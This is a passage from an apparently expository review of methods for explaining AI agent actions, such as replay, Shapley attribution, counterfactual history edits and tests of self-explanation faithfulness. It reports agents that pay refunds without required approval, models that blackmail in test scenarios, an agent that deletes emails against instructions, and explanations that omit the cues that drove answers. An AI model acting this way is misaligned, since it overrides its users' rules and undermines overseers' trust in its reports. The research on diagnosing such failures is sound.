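To check the sentence scores, five people marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and the researchers kept those that all five marked. The top-scoring sentence was one of these 93.75 percent of the time, compared with 81.25 percent for a method that only removes sentences. Those figures match 15 and 13 out of 16, so the difference may be only two cases. A bigger problem is that the annotators judged by reading the trajectories, so their labels show which explanations are plausible. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, that can't establish which are faithful.

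Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, tested the gain score on a larger set of 1,349 trajectories. It ranked the labelled cause first in 36.9 percent of them, compared with 53.7 percent for leave-one-out, which removes one component at a time from the full record. The difference was greatest when the agent had refused an unsafe request (15.4 percent for the gain score against 69.7 percent for leave-one-out). The gain score did better for ordinary actions that served the user's task (62.1 percent against 37.2), possibly because the user's request comes early and later steps repeat it, so removing the request alone changes little. Both methods did worse when other steps separated the cause from the action. These labels are also judgements, which a language model helped to produce, and the paper acknowledges that some trajectories have other plausible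 explanations.

A deeper problem with the gain score is that it depends on what the model has already seen. Suppose the agent had searched the policies before it read its memory, and the page alone had raised the chance of a refund to 70 percent. The page would then score 1.95 and the note 0.25, even though only the order of the two texts had changed.

The score also mixes the decision to refund with the details of the call. The recorded action includes the amount, $80. The order record supplies that number, so it makes the recorded text more likely even if it has no effect on whether the agent pays. This kind of score also doesn't show what the agent would have done instead, or whether it would have searched for a refund policy if it hadn't read the note.

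An operator that runs a model on its own machines can calculate the probability that the model would produce a given text, but companies that sell access to models often don't provide these probabilities. The operator could use a different model for the calculation, but the scores would then describe that model's tendencies rather than those of the agent's model.

### Running forward from a chosen step

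Replay needs no probabilities, and it shows what the agent does instead. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, presents open-source software that makes one of five changes to a recorded run and then lets the agent make every later choice afresh:

| Intervention | In the refund example |
|---|---|
| Draw a step again, changing nothing | The agent writes step 4 afresh |
| Force an action | The agent asks for approval at step 5 |
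| Replace a result | The search at step 3 returns the current policy page |
| Edit the history | The ratings note disappears before step 4 |
| Change the model | A different model takes over from step 4 |

The software continues the run many times after each change and reports how often the bad outcome occurs, with a confidence interval.

Drawing a step again shows whether the outcome still depended on the choice made there, but the results are easy to misread. Suppose a refund depends only on step 4, where the agent writes "policy allows a refund" in 60 percent of runs and pays only in those runs. Steps 1 to 3 come out the same every time. If the shop restarts from step 1, 2, 3 or 4, the agent has to write step 4 again, so it pays in only 60 percent of runs. Restarting from step 5 keeps the original step 4 and gives a refund every time. Steps 1 to 3 therefore each appear to have the same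 effect as step 4, 40 percentage points.

Shah solves this by choosing the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. This is the point of commitment, the last step at which choosing again could still have prevented the outcome. In the example, it is step 4.

The point of commitment shows where the agent settled on the refund but not which text influenced that decision. Drawing step 2 again would return the same ratings note, so the shop would have to edit or replace the note to test its influence. Redrawing also works badly when the agent's choice is nearly certain. If the note made a refund 99 percent likely, almost every new draw would produce another refund, and no step would seem to matter. A small effect at a late step may also be undetectable with 20 runs but obvious with 1,000.

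Testing steps one at a time can also assign too much responsibility. Suppose a run fails only if steps A and B both go wrong, and each independently goes wrong 30 percent of the time. Both went wrong in the recorded run. If we keep A as recorded and rerun B, the run fails 30 percent of the time instead of always, so B seems to account for 70 percentage points of the failure rate. The same test gives A another 70 points, for a total of 140. But a completely fresh run would fail 9 percent of the time, so there are only 91 points to explain.

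Shah divides the responsibility using Shapley values, which come from game theory. A step's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the failure rate, taken over every order in which we could fix the steps as recorded. Fixing A first raises the failure rate from 9 to 30 percent, and fixing it second raises the rate from 30 to 100 percent. These increases of 21 and 70 points average 45.5. B also gets 45.5, so together the two steps account for the full increase of 91 points.

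In a synthetic test with these proportions, Shah's software estimated the two values at 0.44 and 0.45 and gave an irrelevant third step about zero. In another, it correctly identified the second of three steps as decisive. These tests check the arithmetic against known answers, which human labels don't provide, but their "agents" were simple probability models. Nobody knows the right answer for a real agent's run, so the software's explanations of real runs can't be tested in the same way.

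### What happens when a search agent loses a document

Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, used replay on a real agent built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The agent answered questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles and could make up to four searches. The researchers deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, kept everything before it the same and let the agent finish. They did this 23,322 times across a sample of 1,000 questions. They combined the changes in the answer, the quality of the next search and the number of searches into one score. Separately, they gave each document to a model with no history and checked whether the document helped it answer the question.

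The two measures were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.026. For example, one question was about the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. The agent first found a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but did not mention her party. By itself, the passage does not help answer the question, but the agent needed it because it used her name in its next search, which found the party. In the terms of the previous section, the passage influenced the answer without supporting it.

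In 35.7 percent of cases, removing a document made the run worse even though the document hadn't helped the model with no history. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call these documents bridge evidence, but they warn against reading much into the percentage. Only 3.3 percent of documents helped the model with no history, so nearly any document whose removal hurt the agent would count as bridge evidence. If the two effects were unrelated, the figure would have been 35.6 percent.

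The mean score is another reason for caution. It was 1.391, and a document with no effect scores 1.4, so removing documents helped the agent about as much as it hurt it. Some of the 35.7 percent may be runs that any small disturbance would have changed. Replaying each run with nothing removed would show how often it changes by itself. The researchers turned off random sampling to limit such variation but acknowledge that some remained.

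There is better evidence for how such documents affect the agent's searches. Names that distinguished relevant documents from irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next search 6.1 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for names found only in irrelevant documents. The full sample did not confirm a further prediction, that bridge documents in particular would pass on these names.

### The refund with and without its two texts

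Deleting documents one at a time would have misled the shop. Suppose it restores the run to the point just before step 4, prepares four versions of the context and runs 20 continuations of each. These invented counts match the percentages used earlier for the gain score:

| Context | Refunds in 20 runs | Rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 18 | 0.90 | 0.70 to 0.97 |
| Without the policy page | 16 | 0.80 | 0.58 to 0.92 |
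| Without the ratings note | 14 | 0.70 | 0.48 to 0.85 |
| Without either | 2 | 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.30 |

Removing the page lowers the refund rate by 0.10, removing the note lowers it by 0.20, and removing both lowers it by 0.80. Removing one text at a time understates their influence because either text is nearly enough on its own, as either complaint was for order 201 in the database example. The shop has to deal with both, since taking down only the page or deleting only the note would leave most of the refunds in place.

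The Shapley values average the two orders in which the texts could be added:

Policy page: ½ × [(0.90 − 0.80) + (0.70 − 0.10)] = 0.35

Ratings note: ½ × [(0.90 − 0.70) + (0.80 − 0.10)] = 0.45

The Shapley values add up to 0.80, the effect of removing both texts. The gain score gave the note nearly all the credit because it used only the order in which the agent happened to read the texts. For predicting the effect of a repair, the table of rates is more useful than Shapley values. The page's Shapley value is 0.35, but taking the page down would prevent only about 10 refunds in 100 while the note remains.

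Twenty runs of each version are too few to estimate most of these effects precisely. The interval for the effect of removing the page is −0.13 to 0.33, and for the note it is −0.05 to 0.43, so either effect could be zero. Only the effect of removing both is clearly above zero, with an interval of 0.52 to 0.90. Each Shapley value has a margin of error of about 0.16. The difference between the two values equals the difference between the rates without the page and without the note. The interval for that difference is −0.17 to 0.35, so the shop can't tell which text matters more. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true drop from 0.90 to 0.80, it would need about 200 runs of each version.

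Removing one item at a time misses more in some cases than in others. *Agents that Matter* (2026) ranked agents within cooperating groups using leave-one-out and Shapley values, and found average rank correlations between 0.63 and 0.82, depending on the type of intervention. *SkillShapley* (2026) ranked the steps in three sets of instructions for agents. Removing the steps with the highest Shapley values reduced performance faster than removing those ranked highest by leave-one-out.

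Shapley values can mislead too. In *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026), a model scored 0.795 with seven tools, but at most 0.37 with only the tools that had positive Shapley values. Some tools were useful only in combination with others, and averaging over combinations that lacked those other tools made them look worthless.

The shop's counts also depend on where it restarts the run. In these replays, the agent writes step 4 again. If the shop deleted the note but kept the recorded sentence "the order is late and policy allows a refund", the agent would probably still pay, because the sentence could carry the note's influence forward. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, observed this effect with multiple-choice questions. They gave a model hints towards wrong answers, selected reasoning that followed a hint without mentioning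 it, and copied that reasoning into prompts without the hint. The more of it they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer.

### Whether a restored run matches the original

All these comparisons depend on a restored run starting exactly where the original was. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this with a fixed script in place of a language model, so that the model's randomness could not affect the results. The script called tools that failed at random, either 5 or 20 percent of the time. The researchers saved 24 states partway through, restored them and compared what happened next with the original run.

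The restored snapshots were byte-for-byte identical to the saved ones, but the runs continued from them diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one. The cause was the random number generator, which produces a fixed sequence from a starting value. The original run had used part of that sequence by the time of the snapshot, but the snapshot did not record how much. The restored runs therefore began the sequence again, and different tool calls failed. When the researchers also saved the generator's position, every restored run matched the original.

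Comparing restored copies would not have exposed this error, because the five copies of each state always agreed with one another. The final results didn't reveal it either. They never differed, because the script retried failed calls until they worked. A language model might not keep retrying. If the policy search failed in a replay of the kettle refund, the agent might go ahead without the page, and the shop could mistake the effect of the failed search for the effect of its own edit. But the experiment doesn't show how often such differences would change a real agent's choices.

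To explain this one refund, the shop needs an exact replay with the same random draws, but to compare refund rates it only needs restored runs that behave like the original on average. Exact replay may be impossible with a model that another company hosts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to one such model, and the replies differed in all four pairs they could compare. When they ran a model themselves, it reproduced all 34 of its calls. Four pairs is a very small sample, but Shah also warns that hosted models vary even with random sampling turned off.

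Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who claims an agent failed because of something in its history should continue the run from a saved state with that thing removed, replaced or attributed to another source, or use a method that needs less computation and has already been validated against such tests. In either case, they should report how often restored runs with no edits matched the original, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp call a replay certificate. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no existing method that includes one, including Shah's, and their own experiments don't apply the full standard.

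The demand for a certificate seems reasonable, since an edit's effect means little if the restoration alone could have produced it. The demand is harder to meet when the record contains only one original run. The kettle refund happened once, which fits the rate of 18 in 20 in the unedited replays but would also fit a rate of 10 in 20. The shop could get a better reference by repeating the recorded steps to rebuild the state. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test, states rebuilt this way matched the original run in all 24 cases.

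They also distinguish four ways to change a history, which test different explanations:

| Change | In the refund example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct an error | Replace the outdated policy page with the current one | Whether the error mattered |
| Attribute the same words to another source | Move the ratings note into the customer's message | Whether it mattered that the note came from the agent's memory |
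| Substitute neutral text of the same length | Replace the note with one about packaging | Whether the content mattered or only the amount of text |
| Insert something new | Add the note to a similar run that lacked it | Whether the note can produce a refund elsewhere |

The source of a text can affect how an agent treats it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues in which models had made a false claim in their own reasoning. Moving the identical claim to a user's message, a tool result or a memory made the models 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct it explicitly. Deleting the ratings note alone would show the shop that the note mattered, but not whether the agent trusted it because it came from memory.

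Editing the agent's history without changing the world can also create a contradiction. If the shop restored the run to a point after the refund and deleted the refund from the agent's history, the payment system would still show that $80 had gone out. To avoid this, the shop would have to restart the run from before the refund or change both records.

### Edits that the agent would never encounter

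An edit can put the agent in a situation that never arises in practice. The Hold score, for example, requires the probability of a refund when the agent is given only one sentence, with no instructions or customer. Even a simple deletion can look strange to the agent. If the shop removes the ratings note but leaves the call that retrieved it, the agent sees a memory lookup that returned nothing and may start looking for the note. Replacing the note with a harmless one from another run would be less likely to prompt a search.

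Macar and colleagues studied this problem in scenarios where a model might blackmail someone. They tried to discourage the blackmail by adding sentences to the model's reasoning, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences that they wrote by hand or copied from other runs had little effect on the blackmail rate. They then sampled continuations from the model until one expressed the intended idea, and inserted that. These sentences had much larger effects, and some kinds stopped the blackmail entirely. A weak effect from a hand-written edit may therefore mean only that the model treated the text as out of place.

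They also found that a model often repeats a deleted idea later in its reasoning. If the shop deletes "policy allows a refund" from step 4 and the agent makes the same point two sentences later, the refund rate will hardly change, even if the idea is essential. Macar and colleagues deal with this by resampling until the idea stays out of the whole text. In the blackmail scenario, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important until they did this, after which sentences that laid out a plan seemed more important than the rest.

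Some models can sometimes detect changes to their own earlier output. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that contradicted a model's usual preferences into its earlier output, then asked the model whether it had written everything there. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced, identified 9 to 35 percent of the insertions and never flagged unaltered text. It often returned to its usual preference without mentioning the insertion. In one longer test, hidden formatting marks left by the software revealed the edits. These results are a reason to be careful when editing an agent's reasoning. The study doesn't cover changes to tool results or stored notes, which the model didn't write in that conversation.

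Choosing an edit is harder still when the aim is to correct a step. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose three corrections for each step of a failed run, and holds the step responsible if any of them leads to success. But a good enough correction can make up for a mistake made elsewhere in the run, so a success shows that changing the step could have helped, not that the step caused the failure. The prompt for corrections also included the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Leaving the answer out reduced the share of runs repaired by 21 percentage points on a set of difficult web research questions, so some corrections may have supplied information the agent had failed to find.

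For web research, Bonagiri and colleagues also had a model predict how the corrected run would end, without running it. Checks by hand confirmed 91 percent of the repairs on one set of questions and 86 percent on another, so the predictions were fairly reliable. But a prediction is still a model's output and should count for less than a replay.

### Tools with lasting effects

Restoring a run resets the agent's files and context but can't return money or recall an email. Programs usually guard against duplicate actions by recognising a repeated request. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that this fails with language-model agents, because they write slightly different requests after a restore and the software treats each one as new. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with persistent memory, found only 27 that describe any way to roll back a change. It recommends recording the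 results of irreversible actions and returning those results during a replay.

That works as long as the agent repeats the original actions. An edited run may take a new action that has no recorded result, and the shop then needs a simulated tool that can return a realistic one. Shah's demonstrations use only simulated tools, and Shah leaves real tools with lasting effects out of scope. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had an easier case because their agent searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia, which could return real results for any new query.

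In the kettle case, the shop can avoid most of these difficulties. It wants to know whether the agent decides to pay the refund, so each replay can stop when the agent calls the refund tool, before the call goes through. To learn what the agent would do after someone denied approval, the shop would also need to simulate the approval system.

### How many runs it takes

Running 20 continuations for each of the four versions of the refund run requires 80 in total. Detecting a drop of 0.10 requires 200 for each version, or 800 in total. These continuations are short because they end at the refund decision. Macar and colleagues ran 100 continuations for every sentence of reasoning they studied. An agent that had taken hundreds of steps could have thousands of sentences in its context, and if the outcome being studied came much later, each continuation could take hours.

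Testing combinations of texts takes many more runs. With 20 candidate texts and 200 runs per version, removing each text in turn takes 4,200 runs, including those with the full record. Removing every pair as well takes another 38,000. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues consider replay far too computationally demanding to use while training a model, but an investigator studying a single serious incident can do more runs per action than a training program can.

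Scores that take little compute can narrow the search, but they can also rule out texts that matter. The policy page had a gain of only 0.12, so a shop that replayed only high-scoring texts would never test it. The shop could start by removing texts in groups. If deleting everything from memory and search together barely changes the refund rate, it can probably set those texts aside after one comparison. If the rate falls sharply, as it does here, the shop can restore the texts one at a time and would find that either the page or the note alone brings back most of the refunds.

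## Why the agent did not do something else

When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered, "because that's where the money is". He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone. Philosophers and psychologists call the alternative in such a question its foil. People usually leave the foil unstated, and a true answer can be useless if it addresses the wrong one.

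The question "Why did the agent refund the kettle?" has several possible foils. Someone who expected the agent to give a delivery date needs to know about the ratings note and the policy page, while someone who expected it to ask for approval needs to know what happened to the approval rule.

### Guessing the foil

In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) tested how people work out an unstated foil. In one scenario, Frank wants cooler air and Sally opens the window, although the air conditioning would work better. One group of participants chose which of three foils someone had in mind when asking why Sally opened the window. Three other groups read the same scenarios and chose what could happen next, what was most similar to what happened, or what could have happened instead.

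The last group's choices correlated most strongly with the chosen foils, at 0.82, compared with 0.58 for judgments of what could happen next and 0.62 for judgments of similarity. The outcome seems to change which alternative people think of. Once they know that Sally acted, they wonder why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, even if they had expected Frank to do something.

Besch and Gerstenberg also gave the task to four language models. Each model's most common choice matched people's in 12 of 15 scenarios for Llama-3.1-70B, 10 for GPT-5.2, 6 for Mistral-7B and 5 for Qwen2.5-7B. Random guessing among the three options would match in 5 on average. Newer models may do better, but these results are a reason to state the foil, which is easy to do. Otherwise the model has to guess which question to answer.

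### Agents whose choices have exact explanations

The question "Why did the agent do X instead of Y?" has an exact answer if a programmer has written down the agent's options and its rules for choosing among them, as in belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. A BDI agent's goals and plans form a tree, in which some goals require every step below them and others require the agent to pick one branch.

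Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses an agent that wants coffee. It can go to the kitchen, which requires a staff card (its own or a colleague's), to Ann's office if she is in, or to a shop if it has money. It fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. A full explanation of why it fetched its own card has six factors, but only two of them explain why it didn't fetch a colleague's:

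| Factor | Why its own card? | Why not a colleague's? |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | Yes | No |
| A staff card was available | Yes | No |
| Ann was not in her office | Yes | No |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Yes | No |
| It had its own card | Yes | Yes |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Yes | Yes |

The method finds the point in the tree where the path to the action and the path to the foil divide. It drops goals and conditions that both paths share, along with choices made higher up. For example, Ann's absence helps to explain why the agent chose kitchen coffee, but the method drops it because the agent would have needed a card from someone in either case.

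A valid foil is an action the agent didn't take but could have taken in place of the one it took. Winikoff's software checks this by looking for a choice in the tree that has the action taken on one branch and the foil on another, where each could be the first action on its branch. Going to the shop is a valid foil for fetching the card, but paying at the shop is not, because the agent would have to go there first.

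The user gets the short answer only if they state a foil. Otherwise, the software combines the answers for all the valid foils. In the coffee example, this brings back all six factors, because the paths to the card and the shop split at the top of the tree.

Winikoff compared the lengths of contrastive and full explanations on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once full explanations had more than 10 factors, the median length of the contrastive explanations stayed roughly the same, however long the full ones became.

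A study with people gave less clear results. Winikoff analysed responses from 104 participants, who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive explanations, and a third received none. The contrastive group trusted both systems more than the full-explanation group did. But when Winikoff showed everyone both kinds, participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two.

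Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations put people off. A badly chosen foil may also have affected preferences. When the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, its contrastive explanation was "because I have a spatula". The foil was tossing the pancake, so the explanation would not have helped a reader who wondered why the robot flipped it at that moment.

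The study measured trust and confidence, not whether people understood the systems better. Software had generated the explanations from the tree, so they were accurate, but some still lowered confidence.

### Five possible answers for a language-model agent

An agent built on a language model has no such tree, no fixed list of options and no readable rule for choosing among them. Nobody can therefore work out from its code why it did not take an action, although the Whyline could do this for ordinary programs. Winikoff suggests that the contrastive method might extend to other agents by using a graph of their observed behaviour and attributing beliefs and intentions to them. An observer would have to infer those beliefs, whereas a BDI agent's beliefs are part of its program.

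What remains is to test particular explanations. There are at least five reasons why an agent may not have taken an action:

| Possible answer | Test |
|---|---|
| The action was unavailable | Check the tools and permissions at that step, then force the action in a replay |
| The agent lacked information it needed | Search the exact context for the information, then add it and replay |
| The information was there but had no influence | Remove it and see whether the rate of the action stays the same |
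| The agent considered the action and rejected it | Look for the rejection in the reasoning text, then change the stated ground for it and replay |
| The agent sometimes takes the action but didn't this time | Replay the unchanged record many times |

More than one of these explanations can be true. For example, a rule may influence the agent only weakly, so that the agent follows it in some runs and not in others.

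### Information that never reached the agent

Agents often act before they have looked up what they need. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested ten combinations of model and harness on tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge, where the agent first had to establish that the charge was a duplicate and qualified for a refund. When the task required a single action and the agent attempted one, it acted too early in 37 to 67 percent of runs. Once they had the required evidence, nine of the ten combinations acted correctly at least 93 percent of the time.

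Lin and colleagues then made one decisive record unavailable. Three agents still acted in about half of the runs, but their rate of action fell by 37 to 45 percentage points, which shows that they were sensitive to the record.

Compaction can also remove information the agent once had. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and two after the tenth. In real sessions with users, summaries dropped instructions about what not to do or how to work, which would include an approval rule, around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

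Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, examined a case close to the kettle refund. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but told it "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, they sent a scripted message telling it to continue, which did not authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions (37 percent) whose summaries had lost the rule and 2 of the 25 (8 percent) whose summaries kept it.

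Those two groups had different summaries, so the rule may not be the only difference between them. A better test kept the summaries and mailboxes the same and restated the rule in the next message, and the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the rule therefore explains many of the deletions, but the agent sometimes ignored a rule it had just received.

Restoring a rule can have a larger effect. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) wrote a summary that left out a company policy, and the model GLM-5.1 broke the policy in 60 percent of runs. When Chen put the policy back into the same summary, the model never broke it. Chen also found that compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved, but raised the violation rate by 33 to 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's instruction, a memory or a tool's output.

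### Information that the agent saw and did not use

If the information reached the agent, its presence in the log can't explain the omission. *ACCORD* (2026) calls a failure "incomplete" if the agent never fetched the information it needed, and "overlooked" if the information was in the context and the agent acted against it. Fetching more information can repair only incomplete failures.

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions where agents were working. On one set of everyday computing tasks, the model gpt-oss-120b saw documentation saying that a command "returns the complete solution to this task" in 97.5 percent of runs, but used the command in 0.5 percent. On a set of command-line tasks, three models came across a solution file in about 80 percent of runs and opened or ran it in 37 to 50 percent.

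These rates don't show why the agents left the solutions alone. An agent might not realize that the file matters, or it might reject the file because it thinks using it would be cheating. Some other results suggest that inattention was at least part of the cause. On the command-line tasks, gpt-oss-120b used the planted file in 11 percent of runs, and in 37 percent with more reasoning effort. Giving agents a dedicated editing tool made them less likely to use a solution they had seen, perhaps because they went straight to editing.

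An agent can also become less likely to follow a rule that is still in its context. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models a file of formatting rules early in a conversation about a software fault. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73 percent of the time at turn 5 and 33 percent at turn 16, but it always included a required incident number. Three of the four models with detailed data showed this difference between bans and requirements. Repeating the rules restored compliance. The effect is untested for rules about money, but agents might follow a requirement such as "ask for approval above $50" more reliably than a ban such as "never refund more than $50 without approval".

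Sometimes the agent uses the information but handles it badly. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, had agents answer chemistry questions with a simulator whose results are exactly repeatable. By running all 11,007 of the agents' simulations again, they could establish whether an agent had computed the right value, whether that value had appeared in text it received, and whether it had answered with it. The harness either put the simulator's report straight into the context or saved it as a file for the agent to open. For GPT-5.2, the results were:

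| | Report in the context | Report in a file |
|---|---|---|
| Computed the right value | 65.0% | 62.5% |
| Saw it, if computed | 96.6% | 90.7% |
| Answered with it, if seen | 95.3% | 82.4% |

The biggest loss came at the last step. The agents often skipped the report and read a file of their own, which gave the same result with more digits. In one case GPT-5.1 read 2.75065 and cut off the extra digits instead of rounding, so it chose 2.750 over the correct 2.751. Telling the agents to round correctly didn't help, but telling them to answer from the report did. After that, they gave the right answer about 99 percent of the time when they had seen the value.

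### Options that the agent rejects, or appears to

A line of reasoning such as "approval would take too long" may not show why an agent didn't ask for approval, because a model can make a judgement about an action without that judgement controlling what it does. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models either to judge whether a policy allowed an action or to choose from a list of tool calls. Sometimes a model correctly judged that an action should be blocked but still preferred it to the alternatives.

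The researchers could still detect the relevant information in the model's activations when it was choosing. In their main comparison, altering the activations to push the judgement towards "block" changed the preference for the action only 1 to 4 percent as much as altering activations linked to the choice itself. The experiment scored a fixed list of actions rather than letting an agent run freely, but it still gives a reason to test a rejection found in the reasoning text before accepting it as the explanation. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) similarly traces most mismatches between whether a tool is needed and whether the model calls it to the step between recognition and action.

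### Why the agent did not ask for approval

Suppose the shop's agent has a tool for sending approval requests to a manager. The log shows that the tool was on the agent's list at step 5, and a forced call to it succeeds in a replay, so the action was available. The agent also had the information it needed, because the approval rule and the $80 price were both in its context, which had not been compacted.

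The shop now has to test whether the rule had any influence, and it should count requests for approval as well as payments. Removing both the ratings note and the policy page would prevent most of the unapproved payments, but only because the agent would stop giving refunds. Those texts explain why the agent paid rather than just giving a delivery date, but not why it paid rather than asking for approval.

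The shop restores the run to the point just before step 4 and replays four versions 100 times each, stopping when the agent pays, asks or replies. These counts are invented:

| Context | Pays without asking | Asks for approval | Only replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 88 | 4 | 8 |
| Approval rule removed | 90 | 1 | 9 |
| Approval rule repeated just before step 4 | 31 | 60 | 9 |
| Unrelated rule repeated just before step 4 | 87 | 5 | 8 |

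Removing the rule lowers the number of requests from 4 to 1, a difference of 3 percentage points with a 95 percent interval of −2 to 9. So the rule had little or no influence in its original position. Chance also explains little of why the agent did not ask in this run, because it rarely asks even when nothing changes. If it had asked in 45 of the unchanged replays and 1 of those without the rule, the shop would conclude that the rule influenced the agent, but that the agent happened not to ask in this run.

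Repeating the rule raises the number of requests by 56 points (interval 45 to 65). Repeating an unrelated rule has almost no effect, so the reminder's content matters, not just the interruption. This result supports fixing the problem by having the harness repeat the approval rule whenever a refund is likely. It doesn't by itself show that the rule was too far back in the original context, because a reminder also adds emphasis.

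The agent still pays without asking in 31 of the reminded runs. Suppose that in 24 of them its reasoning mentions the rule but says the policy page overrides it. That would be a rejection of the rule, and the shop can test the stated reason by adding "refunds over $50 still need approval" to the page and replaying the reminded version. If the agent then asks for approval in most runs, the page's wording was part of the reason. If it still pays without asking but gives another justification, the shop should doubt the first one too. These replays don't show that the agent rejected the rule in the original run, where step 4 doesn't mention approval.

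## How faithful the agent's own stated reasons are

The sentence in step 4, "the order is late and policy allows a refund", is one of several accounts the shop might have of the kettle refund. If the refund tool has a field for a reason, the log may also contain the words "late delivery" next to the $80. The shop can also ask the agent about the refund the next day, or give the log to a different model and ask for a report. All four accounts might cite the delay and the policy page, but they weren't produced with equal access to the cause of the refund.

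| Account | When a model writes it | What it could reveal about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | Before the action | The text can be part of the cause, because the model reads it when choosing |
| Reason attached to the tool call | During the call | If the tool's name comes first, the model has already chosen the tool when it writes the reason |
| Answer to a later question | After the action | The model can reread the context, minus anything that compaction or the harness has removed |
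| Another model's report | After the action | Only what the log suggests, unless this model also runs experiments |

A language model keeps no memory of making a choice beyond the text of its run. If that text is complete, the model repeats the computations that preceded the refund when it rereads it, so a later answer could in principle draw on them. A different model reading the same log could only infer the cause. Researchers call this possible advantage privileged access, and they disagree about whether models have it.

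### What explanations leave out

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues planted cues in prompts, such as a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues tested how much models' answers depended on their written reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or replacing it with filler. The results varied widely between tasks. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length also often used hints without mentioning them.

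Mayne and colleagues argue that such tests become less informative as models improve, because stronger models fall for fewer planted cues. They instead measured whether a model's explanations help a second model predict its decisions on similar cases. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 7,000 pairs of cases and five predictors. Explanations from every model helped, removing between 11 and 37 percent of the predictors' errors.

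Some explanations misled the predictors. In 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The rate was 15.1 percent for the smallest Qwen 3 model, 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. In decisions about someone's income, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common if the two cases differed in education, but no more common if they differed in sex or race. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly struggled to describe how they used the most relevant facts and weren't hiding a bias. That is mildly reassuring, but these decisions were about a few lines of text, while an agent's context may contain hundreds of facts that its explanation could leave out.

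Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, compared asking a model for its reasons with finding them by experiment. The models had to decide whether two records, such as two camera listings, described the same thing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B each scored how much every field had mattered and proposed an edit to reverse the decision. The researchers checked the scores by deleting fields from the highest-ranked down and measuring how quickly performance fell. They reported the area under the resulting curve, where a lower number means a more faithful ranking.

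| Whole fields | Models' own explanations | Methods that test edits |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve (lower is better) | 0.15 to 0.32 | Below 0.1 |
| Proposed edits that reversed the decision | 63 to 81% | 82 to 100% |

Part of the gap in the bottom row comes from how the explanations are produced. The experimental methods change the records until the decision flips, so the edits they find should nearly always work. A model that writes its explanation in a single reply can't test any edits. Still, someone who relied on the model's explanations would often have changed the wrong field.

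Changing the wording of the request also often produced only weakly related rankings of the same fields. With two of the three prompting styles, Claude's rankings were much less faithful when its decision was wrong, which is when an overseer is most likely to want an explanation. Adding worked examples to the prompt removed most of that difference, and the other two models showed almost no such difference.

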